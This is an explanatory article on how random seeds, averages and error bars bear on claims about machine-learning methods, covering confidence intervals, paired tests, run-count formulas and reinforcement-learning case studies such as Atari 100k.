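# Random seeds, averages and error bars: what they show about the reliability of machine-learning methods

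## What a mean over seeds and its error bar measure

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs acquire their behaviour from data. The core of such a program is a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. A training algorithm sets the weights. It runs the model on a small batch of examples, measures the error, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this with the next batch, often for many thousands of steps. Researchers then score the trained model on a benchmark, a public task with a set of test examples that were not used in training. For instance, CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. An accuracy of 91.2 on CIFAR-10 means that the model classified 91.2% of the test images correctly.

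Before training starts, the researcher has to choose the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of the weight shifts (the learning rate), the number of examples in a batch and the number of layers in the model. The program sets other things at random, such as the starting values of the weights and the order of the examples, using a pseudo-random number generator. The generator turns one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that looks random but is the same every time that seed is used. A run is one complete training with one seed, and it yields one score.

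Researchers who propose a new method often run it 10 or 20 times, run a baseline (the method they compare it with) as many times, and report results like 91.2 ± 0.8. On that basis they may call the new method better, reliable, or robust to its hyperparameters. These are different claims, and the same runs can support one but have no bearing on another. Which claims they support depends on what the "±" stands for and on what the researchers changed from one run to the next.

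### Why two runs of the same code differ

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) measured the effect of each source of randomness in training separately. They trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, changing one source at a time and holding the others constant, with 100 runs for each. The standard deviation of the scores (roughly, the typical distance of a run from the average) was 0.23 percentage points when only the starting weights changed, 0.25 when only the order of the training images changed, and 0.23 when only the random crops and flips of the images changed. Changing all the sources at once gave 0.26, only slightly more than changing any one of them.

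One source of variation that Summers and Dinneen studied has no seed. Graphics processors split a calculation into parts that run side by side, and the rounding errors depend on the order in which the parts finish. The library they used, cuDNN, lets this order vary because that is faster. A user can turn this variation off, which reduces speed by about 15%, but cannot make a run repeat a particular order. When this was the only source of variation, the standard deviation was 0.22. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) reports the same effect in other software, where training on a graphics processor produced different models even with identical seeds for the starting weights and the order of the data.

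To find out why rounding errors matter as much as a completely new start, Summers and Dinneen changed a single weight by the smallest amount the computer's number format allows and left everything else alone. After one pass through the training data, the two models differed by 0.18 points of accuracy, and after three passes by 10.42. Both then settled near 90%, but as different models with slightly different scores. Over 100 repetitions, the final scores varied about as much as they had with new seeds. Training amplifies any disturbance, so its origin hardly matters. A score from a single run is therefore one draw from a distribution, and reusing the seed is not always enough to reproduce it.

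### Three quantities behind one "±"

Suppose n runs give the scores x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, with mean x̄. The standard deviation is

s = √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ]

and describes the runs. If the scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about two thirds of all runs fall within one standard deviation of the mean. Further runs give a better estimate of this spread, but they do not make it smaller, because the spread is a property of the method and its settings.

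The standard error is

SE = s / √n

and describes the mean. If another team repeated the whole experiment with n new seeds, its mean would typically miss the true mean by about this much. Here more runs do help, though slowly: halving the standard error takes four times as many.

The 95% confidence interval is

x̄ ± t × s / √n

where the multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. It is 2.26 for 10 runs, 2.09 for 20, and approaches 1.96 as the number grows. The multiplier is larger in small samples because, as Krishnamachari (2026) explains in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, s is then itself a shaky estimate. Over many repetitions of the experiment, 95% of intervals built in this way contain the true mean. The formulas assume independent runs, and with few runs the interval also assumes roughly normal scores. Some methods break the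 second assumption badly, among them those for simulated control, where an average can hide failed runs.

Suppose a method has a mean accuracy of 91.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and a baseline has a mean of 90.5 and a standard deviation of 0.9. The table gives the number that could follow the "±" in each case, assuming each standard deviation is the same for 10 runs as for 20.

| Meaning of "±" | Method, 10 runs | Method, 20 runs | Baseline, 10 runs | Baseline, 20 runs |
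|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Standard error | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Half-width of 95% confidence interval | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.42 |

So 91.2 ± 0.80, 91.2 ± 0.25 and 91.2 ± 0.57 can all describe the same ten runs. If the bar is unlabelled, readers have to guess what it shows, and they can be wrong by a factor of three. Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, finds that when AI companies plot error bars at all, they mostly plot one standard error in each direction and often don't label the bars clearly. Such a bar has only about a 68% chance of covering the true value (nearer 66% with ten runs), yet readers tend to assume it is almost certain to. Many results have no error bar. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the industry habit of bolding the highest score without necessarily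 testing whether its lead is significant.

### What NeurIPS asks authors to state

In 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, added a checklist to its submissions, drawing on an earlier reproducibility checklist and advice from dozens of researchers (NeurIPS, 2021). The statistical part began as a single question about whether authors had reported error bars. In *Standard error of what now*, Recht (2025) describes how it grew into a set of rules, most of them added in 2024.

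In the current version, from NeurIPS (2026), this is item 7. Authors may answer "Yes" if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests at least for the experiments behind their main claims. They should name the source of variation that the bars capture, such as the split into training and test data, the initialization, or the whole run under given conditions. They should also explain how they calculated the bars and under what assumptions, and say whether a bar is a standard deviation or a standard error. A bar of one standard error is acceptable if they say so. Item 7 sets no minimum number of runs. Authors may also answer "No" with a reason, such as the amount of computation required, and this is generally not a ground for rejection.

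Recht, a machine-learning researcher, thinks the rules are bureaucracy. He agrees that it is worth checking whether a randomized algorithm gives a stable result, but argues that nobody has shown that the longer rules make papers better, and that the ideas that advanced the field came from intuition. In his view, if a machine solves one of 15 hard questions on a test, that is interesting whatever the standard error. *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* (2025), a blog post that discusses his complaint, shares some of his worry about work that only looks rigorous, but asks what the alternative is when authors publish error bars that readers cannot interpret. Recht has a point about results that show something can be done. But an average lead of 0.7 points is a claim about a distribution, and a reader cannot judge it without knowing the spread, the number of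 runs and which of the three quantities the error bars show.

### Overlapping bars and the difference between two means

Even when error bars are well labelled, readers can misjudge a difference by calling it real if the bars are apart and doubtful if they overlap. In the worked example, this rule gives the wrong answer both when the bars are apart and when they overlap.

With 10 runs and standard-error bars, the method's bar extends from 90.95 to 91.45 and the baseline's from 90.22 to 90.78. The bars don't overlap, but these results are not enough to conclude that the method is better. With 20 runs and 95% confidence intervals, the method's bar extends from 90.83 to 91.57 and the baseline's from 90.08 to 90.92. These results are enough to conclude that the method is better, even though the bars overlap.

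What the comparison needs is an interval for the difference itself. If the two sets of runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is

SE(difference) = √( s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ )

which for 10 runs each is √(0.064 + 0.081) = 0.38. Welch's version of the t-test, which does not assume that the two methods have the same spread, gives about 18 degrees of freedom here and a multiplier of 2.10. The 95% interval for the difference is then 0.7 ± 0.80, or about −0.10 to 1.50. Ten runs are compatible with an advantage of a point and a half and also with none at all. With 20 runs the standard error falls to 0.27 and the interval runs from about 0.15 to 1.25. It excludes zero, so these runs do support a higher mean, although the advantage might be as small as 0.15.

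Checking by eye whether error bars overlap is a poor test of whether two means differ, because independent uncertainties combine through their squares. When two means have the same standard error, the standard error of their difference is 1.41 times as large, not twice as large. In a large sample, a gap of 2.77 times the standard error of either mean is therefore significant at the 5% level. Two 95% bars stop overlapping only at 3.92 standard errors, which is too strict, and two standard-error bars stop overlapping at 2, which is too lax. Arawjo calculates that 95% bars that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006, so a gap at least that large would occur about six times in a thousand if the true means were equal. Standard-deviation bars are no use for this test because they don't narrow as runs are added. In the example they run from 90.4 to 92.0 and from 89.6 to 91.4, and they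 would still overlap after a million runs. Krishnamachari recommends plotting the interval for the difference whenever the claim is comparative. The number of runs a comparison needs has to be calculated separately, and depends on the size of the difference worth detecting.

### What pairing runs adds

The calculation so far treats the 20 trainings (ten of each method) as unrelated. Researchers can instead arrange them in pairs, giving run 1 of both methods the same seed or the same division of the data, and so on for the other runs. They subtract the scores within each pair and put an interval around the mean of the ten differences. That mean is still 0.7. Its standard error changes, and Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the factor:

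SE(paired) = SE(independent) × √( 1 − 2ρs₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²) )

ρ is the correlation between the two methods' scores across seeds. It is 1 if a seed that is lucky for one method is always equally lucky for the other, and 0 if luck with one is unrelated to luck with the other. At a correlation of 0.5, the standard error in the example drops from 0.38 to 0.27, and ten pairs give an interval of 0.09 to 1.31. Pairing reduces the standard error about as much as ten more runs of each method would, but needs no extra runs.

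At a correlation of zero, pairing leaves the standard error unchanged. The interval still gets slightly wider, −0.16 to 1.56, because ten differences leave only nine degrees of freedom, compared with about eighteen in Welch's test. In this example, pairing narrows the interval only if the correlation is above about 0.14. A negative correlation increases the standard error and makes the interval wider still.

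The benefit of pairing depends on how strongly two methods' results correlate when they share a seed. Sharma measured this correlation in a simulated economy of 100 households, with a government that learns its own tax policy, comparing governments with and without a universal basic income. Across 22 shared seeds, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. When the government was trained to balance output against equality, the paired interval for the basic income's effect on the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, ran from −0.052 to −0.027. Analysing the same 44 runs as independent gave an interval from −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

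That is one simulator, and Sharma suspects that its seed decides which of a few tax regimes the government settles into, whether or not it can pay a basic income. There is reason to expect less from shared seeds in image classification. Summers and Dinneen found that changing one weight very slightly leads to a model about as different as a new seed would, so two methods that differ in anything of substance should soon diverge even from identical starting weights. Krishnamachari warns that two programs with the same seed may use their random numbers in a different order and so end up sharing nothing. It is safer to generate the shared workload or data split once and give it to both programs.

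### The standard deviation is an estimate too

Authors who want to call a method reliable, in the sense that it performs consistently when someone retrains it, usually point to a small standard deviation. But ten runs measure a spread much less well than they measure a mean. For normally distributed scores the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs

from s × √( (n − 1) / χ²₀.₉₇₅ ) to s × √( (n − 1) / χ²₀.₀₂₅ )

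where the two χ² values are the points below which the chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom has 97.5% and 2.5% of its probability. For 10 runs they are 19.02 and 2.70, so the interval reaches from 0.69 to 1.83 times the estimate. For 20 runs it reaches from 0.76 to 1.46 times.

In the worked example, the method's standard deviation over ten runs is 0.8, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.46, and the baseline's is 0.9, with an interval from 0.62 to 1.64. The baseline's estimate is one eighth larger, but the 95% interval for the ratio of the baseline's standard deviation to the method's goes from 0.56 to 2.26. With 20 runs it would still go from 0.71 to 1.79. These data therefore give no grounds for calling either method steadier. Intervals for a standard deviation also depend more heavily than intervals for a mean on the assumption that results are normally distributed, and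 one or two failed runs can invalidate them.

Authors seldom report the uncertainty in a standard deviation. Summers and Dinneen ran 100 runs for each source of variation and did report it; a typical entry in their results is a standard deviation of 0.23 with an error of 0.02. With 100 runs, the standard error of a standard deviation is about 7% of its value, compared with 24% with ten runs.

### Noise from the test set

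Seeds are not the only source of chance in a benchmark score. The test examples are a sample as well, and another sample of the same kind would have given the same model a different score. If a model has true accuracy p and the test set consists of M independent examples, each answer is right with probability p, and the binomial formula gives the standard error of the measured accuracy:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / M )

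For a model with 91.2% accuracy, the standard error from the finite test set is 0.28 percentage points with 10,000 test examples, 0.90 with 1,000 and 2.8 with 100. Averaging over more seeds reduces only the part of this error that comes from examples the model gets right in some runs and wrong in others. The rest comes from the choice of test examples and remains unless the test set changes. A mean over a thousand seeds on 100 questions therefore gives a precise estimate of accuracy on those questions, but a less precise estimate of accuracy on similar questions in general.

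M has to be the number of independent examples. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, analyses classifiers that decide whether a camera can see a given mouse in each second of video. The test set has 20,343 one-second examples, but they come from 176 combinations of a mouse and a video clip, and neighbouring seconds are nearly identical. Williams averages within each combination and uses a sample size of 176.

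Pairing results by test example is more dependable than pairing them by seed, since a hard example tends to be hard for every model. The University of Edinburgh's course notes *Error bars* give an extreme case: if one model's error is lower by 0.1 on every one of 1,000 test cases, it is surely the better model, even if the standard error of each model's average is 0.5. When answers are either right or wrong, only the examples that exactly one model gets right affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose two models score 91.2% and 90.5% on the same 10,000 images, with 285 images that only the first gets right and 215 that only the second does. The standard error of the difference is then 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.41 if the models had been tested on separate sets. McNemar's test, a standard significance test for such counts, gives a statistic of (285 − 215 − 1)²/500 ≈ 9.5 and a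 p-value of about 0.002. Williams describes this test but, because of the criticisms of significance testing, recommends a Bayesian version, which also assesses whether the difference is large enough to matter in practice.

The p-value is strong evidence that the first of these two trained models is more accurate, but it does not settle which method is better. Williams distinguishes comparing predictors (finished models) from comparing learning algorithms (the procedures that produce them). In the worked example, the difference between one run of the method and one run of the baseline has a mean of 0.7 points and a standard deviation of √(0.64 + 0.81) = 1.2 points, so if both were trained afresh, the baseline would score higher about 28% of the time. The test on the images is therefore suited to choosing between two existing models, while recommending a method requires the repeated runs.

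### Fixed factors, random factors and four claims

Williams borrows a distinction from the design of experiments that puts these cases in order. A fixed factor is one whose particular values interest the experimenter, such as the choice between method and baseline. A random factor takes values drawn from a large set of possible ones, such as seeds or test examples, and the experimenter wants conclusions that hold for values not yet drawn. For one random factor Williams writes the score as

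zᵢⱼ = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + εᵢⱼ

where μ is the overall mean, αᵢ the effect of method i, βⱼ the effect of, say, test example j, and εᵢⱼ whatever remains. Subtracting one method's score from the other's on the same example cancels βⱼ, and this is why pairing works. A second random factor needs a term of its own. Anything that the experimenter never varied has no term. It disappears into μ and αᵢ, and the error bar carries no trace of it. A result generalizes only over what was varied.

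Ten runs with different seeds at a learning rate of 0.1 allow a conclusion about new seeds at that learning rate. Ten thousand such runs would bring the standard error close to zero but would still provide no information about a learning rate of 0.03. Williams assumes that researchers have already optimized each method's hyperparameters on separate validation data. The comparison is then between tuned methods, and its result depends on how carefully the researchers tuned each one.

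It helps to distinguish four claims. The first is that the method has a higher mean, meaning that its expected score exceeds the baseline's at the stated settings and on the stated benchmark. An interval for the difference in means is direct evidence about this claim. In the example, the interval from 20 runs supports it, but the interval from 10 runs does not.

The evidence for run-to-run reliability is the spread of the scores, together with the uncertainty of that spread. A method can have a higher mean than another and still be less reliable. The University of Edinburgh notes, like many papers, use "robust" to mean consistent from one training run to the next, which a standard deviation over seeds does measure. But a reader may easily misread it as a claim about other settings or other data.

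Networks with similar scores on the usual benchmark can behave very differently on other data, and an error bar on the benchmark score doesn't show the difference. In *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025) studied networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network. They varied the rule for drawing the starting weights, then tested the trained networks on clean data and on data that an attacker had subtly altered. A good choice of rule kept performance on the clean data and improved resistance to the attacks, with gaps of up to 50% between rules.

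The remaining claim is robustness to hyperparameters, or low hyperparameter sensitivity, which means that the method performs well even if its user does not choose the settings well. Only runs at other settings can test this. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* asks more generally whether an improvement over a baseline holds across hyperparameter settings and kinds of input, and how the two interact. The NeurIPS checklist has related items. Item 1 says that claims should reflect how far the results can be expected to generalize, item 2 asks authors to consider the scope of their claims if they tested a method on few datasets or with few runs, and item 6 asks which hyperparameters they used and how they chose them. But an author can answer "Yes" to both item 6 and item 7, which covers error bars, even if every run used the same hyperparameter setting.

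## One algorithm in two groups: how many runs a comparison needs

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a game or a simulated robot, receives a numerical reward, and gradually adjusts its policy (the rule it uses to pick actions) to collect more reward. Its early actions determine what data it learns from next, so small chance differences at the start can make two runs turn out very differently.

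In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) showed how misleading an average over such runs can be. They used TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, to train HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot rewarded for running forward. They did ten runs with the same hyperparameters, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two averages looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

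The same figures had appeared slightly earlier in a workshop paper from an overlapping team, *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2017). The team had noticed that some public code included a routine for finding the best random seed. They wanted to know whether a researcher could make a baseline look significantly worse, or a new method significantly better, just by choosing the seeds. Five runs was normal at the time. Of seven earlier papers that Henderson and colleagues tabulated, most had used five or fewer runs, and two had averaged only their best few.

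### What the split can show

Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, so the result can depend on how the researchers chose the groups. Both papers describe the division as random and report one division for each algorithm and task. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the same procedure gave p = 0.18, which is not statistically significant.

A p-value is calculated on the assumption that there is no true difference. Here that assumption was correct, because both groups came from the same code and settings, so the p-value can't be evidence that the groups differ. If the division was random and the test's assumptions held, the p-value means that about one division in 600 would look this extreme. This interpretation doesn't hold if someone searched through the divisions for a striking one. When all 126 divisions are ranked by the gap between the two averages, about six fall in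 the most extreme 5%, whatever the scores are.

The p-value of 0.0016 depends on what the t-test assumes about the distribution of the scores, because a ranking of 126 divisions cannot give a p-value below 1/126, or about 0.008. The published t and p also cannot both come from one ordinary t-test on ten final scores, since a t of −9.09 with eight degrees of freedom would give a p of about 0.00002. Islam and colleagues explain in a footnote that they averaged the test across the whole training curve. An average of many p-values does not have the same error rate as a single p-value, and testing more points on the same curves adds no new runs.

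The size of t is also odd. Even putting the five best of ten normally distributed scores in one group and the five worst in the other typically gives a t of only about 4.2. An average t of 9 suggests either that the runs fell into two clusters or that the test treated points along a curve as separate runs.

The experiment still shows that two averages of five runs can look decisively different even when both come from the same algorithm. A researcher planning a comparison also needs to know how often this happens, which the experiment does not show.

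### False positives and missed differences

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, examine how often a test reports a difference between two groups of runs when there is none. They first compare "Algo1" and "Algo2", with five runs each on HalfCheetah, and find a difference with p = 0.031 by Welch's t-test. They then reveal that both are the same implementation of DDPG, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, so the result is a false positive. Testing at the 5% level is supposed to limit false positives to one in twenty comparisons where no real difference exists.

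To check how often tests find a difference where there is none, Colas and colleagues took 42 runs of one algorithm, drew two groups at random, tested them against each other, and repeated this many times. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test gave false positives slightly more than 5% of the time. A bootstrap test, which resamples the observed scores to see how much the averages vary, gave them about 10% of the time. Five runs are too few to represent the underlying distribution, and the scores seemed to have two peaks, which also makes the t-test slightly less accurate. False positives from Welch's test are therefore uncommon in any one comparison, but a paper with twenty independent comparisons at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one. Colas and colleagues recommend correcting for the number of comparisons.

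The opposite error is a false negative, where the test misses a real difference. Statistical power is the probability of avoiding this error for a difference of a given size. Colas and colleagues compared two variants of DDPG that explore in different ways. After five runs each, the averages were 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990, and Welch's test gave p = 0.1. They calculated that the test would miss a true difference of this size 51% of the time with five runs of each variant and 19% of the time with ten. They then ran each variant ten times and obtained p = 0.0037.

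The non-significant result at five runs is not evidence that the variants perform the same. Showing that two methods are equal takes a separate calculation, which has its own required number of runs.

### The run-count formula

The number of runs needed follows from the standard error of the difference. If both methods have a run-to-run standard deviation σ and each gets n runs, it simplifies to

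SE = σ × √(2/n)

At the 5% level, researchers call a difference significant if the observed gap exceeds 1.96 SE. If the true difference is Δ, the observed gaps scatter around Δ, and 80% of them lie above Δ − 0.84 SE. Power therefore reaches 80% when Δ − 0.84 SE equals 1.96 SE, which means

Δ = 2.80 × σ × √(2/n)

and solving for n gives

n = 2 × 2.80² × (σ/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)² runs per method.

With a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a gain of 5 points takes about 16 runs of each method, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes 99. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. An exact calculation with the t distribution adds one run to each figure. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) gets the same three numbers for reinforcement learning applied to language models, where the measured standard deviation was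 about 5 points. Verma concludes that most published gains of 2 points are based on too few runs.

In the earlier worked example, the method led by 0.7 points, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.9. If 0.7 is the true difference, the formula gives about 24 runs of each method as the number needed. Ten runs of each would detect the difference only about 41% of the time and twenty about 72%, so it was somewhat lucky that the twenty-run comparison excluded zero.

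With low power, the gains that reach significance also tend to be exaggerated. If the true gain is 2 points, the standard deviation is 5 points and each method gets five runs, the observed gain must exceed about 7.3 points to be significant. Any significant gain is therefore more than three times the true one, and a second team that repeats the experiment will probably find a much smaller gain.

The σ in the formula must measure how much independent runs differ. Verma therefore warns against using the variation between checkpoints of a single run or the sampling error of a finite test set. Because σ is estimated from data, the required number of runs is also uncertain. If a researcher estimates σ from a pilot of five runs, the 95% interval for the required number is 0.36 to 8.3 times the calculated value. With a pilot of twenty runs, it is 0.58 to 2.1 times.

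Colas and colleagues work through what can go wrong. To detect a difference of 0.9 standard deviations they needed 17 runs, but a pilot of five that happened to underestimate the spread by 40% would have led them to choose 7, which gives roughly even odds of missing the difference. Their guidelines follow from such cases:

- use Welch's test and not the bootstrap, at a level stricter than 5%
- estimate the standard deviations from a pilot of at least 20 runs
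- then do more runs than the calculation prescribes.

A follow-up, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), compares a wider set of tests by false-positive rate and power.

### Results that change as runs are added

Faster simulators now let researchers measure how results change as they add seeds. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for agents that must earn reward while keeping a measure of harm below a limit. They trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. Averaged over tasks, the half-width of the 95% confidence interval was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five.

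Much of that early drop comes from the t multiplier, which is 12.7 for two runs, 4.3 for three and 2.8 for five. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks. Each extra seed does add little, but an interval of plus or minus 22% is too wide to rank two methods that differ by 10%. Their main results use ten seeds and have intervals of about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest, where an agent occasionally fails to learn anything useful.

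On two of the tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with twenty because the first three runs happened to give similar results. A reader can't tell from a three-seed error bar alone whether this has happened.

The same study also shows that a ranking can depend on a hyperparameter setting. Several of the algorithms share a clip range, which limits how much an update can change the policy. On a block-pushing task, lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three algorithms from between 25 and 34 to about 81, and they overtook the previous leader. The ten seeds run at 0.3 had measured the ranking at that setting well, but no number of extra seeds there could have shown that the ranking would change at 0.1.

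With very few seeds, even the direction of a difference is uncertain. In *Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation*, Peng (2025) compared two ways of resampling data for ensembles of decision trees. Each tree learns from a random resample, and the examples left out are used to estimate its error. One method was the usual one, and the other fixes the number of distinct examples in each resample. Peng used 100 seeds, where the original work had presented three. Six of the 57 comparisons reached p < 0.05, while chance alone would produce about three. Four of those six went in the opposite direction to the one Peng says three seeds would suggest.

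Peng's leading example is a second-stage model for Boston house prices. With the new resampling, its squared error changed by −0.19, +0.75 and −0.05 at three commonly used seeds, and by +0.21 on average over 100 seeds (p = 0.0005). The error fell at two of the three seeds, but the average change across the three was +0.17, close to the 100-seed average. The conclusion therefore reverses only if one counts how many seeds went each way or looks at just the first seed.

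A clearer case is a measure of tree stability on a synthetic dataset called waveform, where the average is +0.008 over three seeds and −0.0035 over 100. The 100-seed result has p = 0.014, but it would not be significant after correcting for 57 comparisons. Given the spread in the Boston data, an average of three seeds would have the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time. Detecting the effect there, an increase in error of about 1%, with 80% power would take nearly 70 pairs of runs. Peng considers three seeds enough for reporting an ordinary error rate, but not for measures of stability or for models built on the ensemble's predictions.

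### When more seeds do not help

The formula gives the number of runs, but variation between runs may not be the main source of uncertainty. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) separated the sources of uncertainty in XLand-MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. The agent had 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball, and could see only the cells in front of it. An agent with a memory (an LSTM network) succeeded on 84.0% of 64 test maps, and a smaller agent without memory succeeded on 58.9%. Both trained on the same 30 seeds. Reveron-Fonseca then replayed every trained agent three more times on the same maps, because the agents choose their actions partly at random.

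The audit's run counts for final success on those 64 maps are similar to the ones above. A comparison needs 3 paired seeds for a gap of 20 points, 11 for 10 points and 43 for 5 points. Evaluating each agent three times would reduce the 43 seeds only to 36, because most of the variation came from training.

The yes-or-no verdict on whether a run had "acquired" the task showed the opposite pattern. About 76% of the variation in that verdict was evaluation noise, and replaying the same trained agents changed it for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of successful runs would take 93 seeds with one evaluation each, or 46 with three.

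A claim about new maps is harder to support, because the 64 test maps are themselves a sample. The variance of an agent's mean score then includes the variance between maps divided by the number of maps, and adding seeds does not reduce this term. For the agent without memory, this term alone gives a 95% interval of about ±7.4 points. Narrowing the interval to ±5 would require at least about 140 maps, even with infinitely many seeds. For the gap between the two agents, an interval of ±5 points requires 21 seeds if the claim is about the 64 maps and 178 if it is about maps in general.

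More runs also cannot show why one method wins. Thirty seeds were ample to establish the LSTM's lead of 25 points, but explaining it took a different experiment. The reward shrank with every step, and only the LSTM could keep track of time. When Reveron-Fonseca gave a memory-free network of the same size the current step number, that network came within 3.3 points of the LSTM on new maps. This suggests that most of the lead came from tracking time rather than from remembering what the agent had seen, as it had first appeared.

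### If 99 runs are unaffordable

When one run takes a week on a cluster, nobody will run each method 99 times to confirm a gain of 2 points. But many comparisons don't need that many runs. For smaller numbers of runs, the table gives the true difference that a two-sided t-test detects 80% of the time, assuming normally distributed scores.

| Runs per method | Detectable difference, in standard deviations | With a standard deviation of 5 points |
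|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 | 15 points |
| 5 | 2.0 | 10 points |
| 10 | 1.3 | 6.6 points |
| 20 | 0.9 | 4.5 points |
| 100 | 0.4 | 2.0 points |

A few runs are enough when the difference between algorithms is large compared with the spread between runs. Henderson and colleagues ran PPO and DDPG five times each on a simulated swimmer. PPO averaged 107 and DDPG 31 (t = 8.33), and more runs would hardly have changed the conclusion. On HalfCheetah, five runs each of DDPG and another algorithm, ACKTR, averaged 5,037 and 3,888. That difference is more than 1,100 points, but the p-value was 0.10. Five runs were enough for the first comparison but not the second, so Henderson and colleagues do not recommend a fixed number.

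A pilot can settle which case applies. It estimates the run-to-run spread and may reveal clusters or failed runs that make a t-test doubtful. If the researcher also evaluates each trained model several times, the pilot shows whether to spend the remaining budget on runs, evaluations or test cases. But it is a poor guide to the size of the difference, since an estimate from five runs can easily be off by a factor of two. It is safer to decide, before seeing any results, the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and to use that in the formula.

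Running both methods on the same seeds can reduce the number of runs needed. Sharma notes that the two methods' scores can correlate across shared seeds in simulations, and when they do, the required number is multiplied by one minus the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, the 99 runs of each method become about 50 pairs. In the grid world, however, the paired differences varied about as much as they would with independent runs, so sharing seeds barely reduced the number needed. A steadier training setup can help more, because the required number depends on the square of the standard deviation. Verma reports that training with weights stored in a compressed 4-bit format cut the standard deviation to about a third and the required seeds from 56 to about 7.

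Researchers can also add runs in stages and stop early if the difference is large. They need a test designed for this, such as *AdaStop* (2023), because repeating an ordinary test after every new run and stopping at the first p below 0.05 raises the false positive rate well above 5%.

Computing time also depends on the simulator. Reveron-Fonseca's 60 runs and their re-evaluations took about six and a half hours on a laptop. Tomilin and colleagues ran hundreds of trainings in two weeks on one graphics processor, and estimate that the older benchmark they compare with would have taken almost a year.

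If none of this makes the required number of runs feasible, the researcher can still publish the result with a smaller claim. Five runs of each method with a standard deviation of 5 points give an interval of about ±7 points around the observed difference. That can rule out a large loss or establish a large gain, but a 2-point improvement would remain a guess for others to test.

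## Atari 100k: published rankings checked with 100 runs

Reinforcement-learning papers often rank algorithms by combining their scores on many tasks, such as Atari games, into one number. How the scores are combined affects how much the result varies between sets of runs, and sometimes which algorithm ranks first.

Atari 100k is such a suite. It contains 26 games for the Atari 2600 console, and an algorithm may take only 100,000 steps in each. The agent repeats every action for four frames, so this comes to 400,000 frames, or roughly two hours of play, as *CURL* (2020) explains. Games award points on very different scales, so researchers convert each score using two reference players:

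normalized score = (agent − random player) / (average human − random player)

The normalized score sets random play at 0 and human level at 1, with no upper limit. If random play earns 100 points, a human 1,100 and the agent 400, the agent's normalized score is 0.30. Lim, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, averaged the results of four agents and got 6.35 on Boxing but 0.014 on Seaquest. A mean over the 26 games therefore depends mostly on a few games with huge scores. To avoid this, researchers usually reported the median. They averaged the runs within each game, ranked the 26 averages and took the midpoint of the 13th and 14th.

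### A hundred runs of five algorithms

Most published results on the benchmark came from three or five runs per game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) checked five influential algorithms with 100 runs each on every game. All five build on an older algorithm, Rainbow. DER and OTR adapt it to learn from little data, and DrQ, CURL and SPR add ways of learning more from the screen images. DrQ's own code picked a random action 5% of the time during testing, so the team also ran it with the standard test settings. This took 15,600 training runs, and a second set of 100 runs of DER on each game brought the total to 18,200, which would take one graphics processor between 2,400 and 3,600 days.

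To imitate smaller studies, the team then drew N of the 100 runs at random, with replacement, and calculated the median that a study with N runs would have reported. They repeated this 100,000 times for values of N from 3 to 100. The medians varied widely. With five runs each, the 95% interval for the lead of DrQ (at standard test settings) over DER ran from 0.01 to 0.21, and the interval for SPR's lead over DrQ ran from −0.09 to 0.18. The published figures ranked OTR above DER, but the larger sample suggests that DER may be better.

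The median is also biased, so its error doesn't average out over many studies. Suppose an algorithm always scores 0.1 on one game and 1.0 on another, and on a third scores 0 or 0.6 with equal probability. The true averages are 0.1, 1.0 and 0.3, so their median is 0.3. But a single run gives a median of 0.1 if the third score is 0 and 0.6 if it is 0.6, which averages 0.35. If the algorithm scored 0.4 instead of 1.0 on the second game, the true median would still be 0.3, but the single-run medians would average 0.25. The bias arises because noise changes the order of the games, and its direction depends on which scores lie near the middle.

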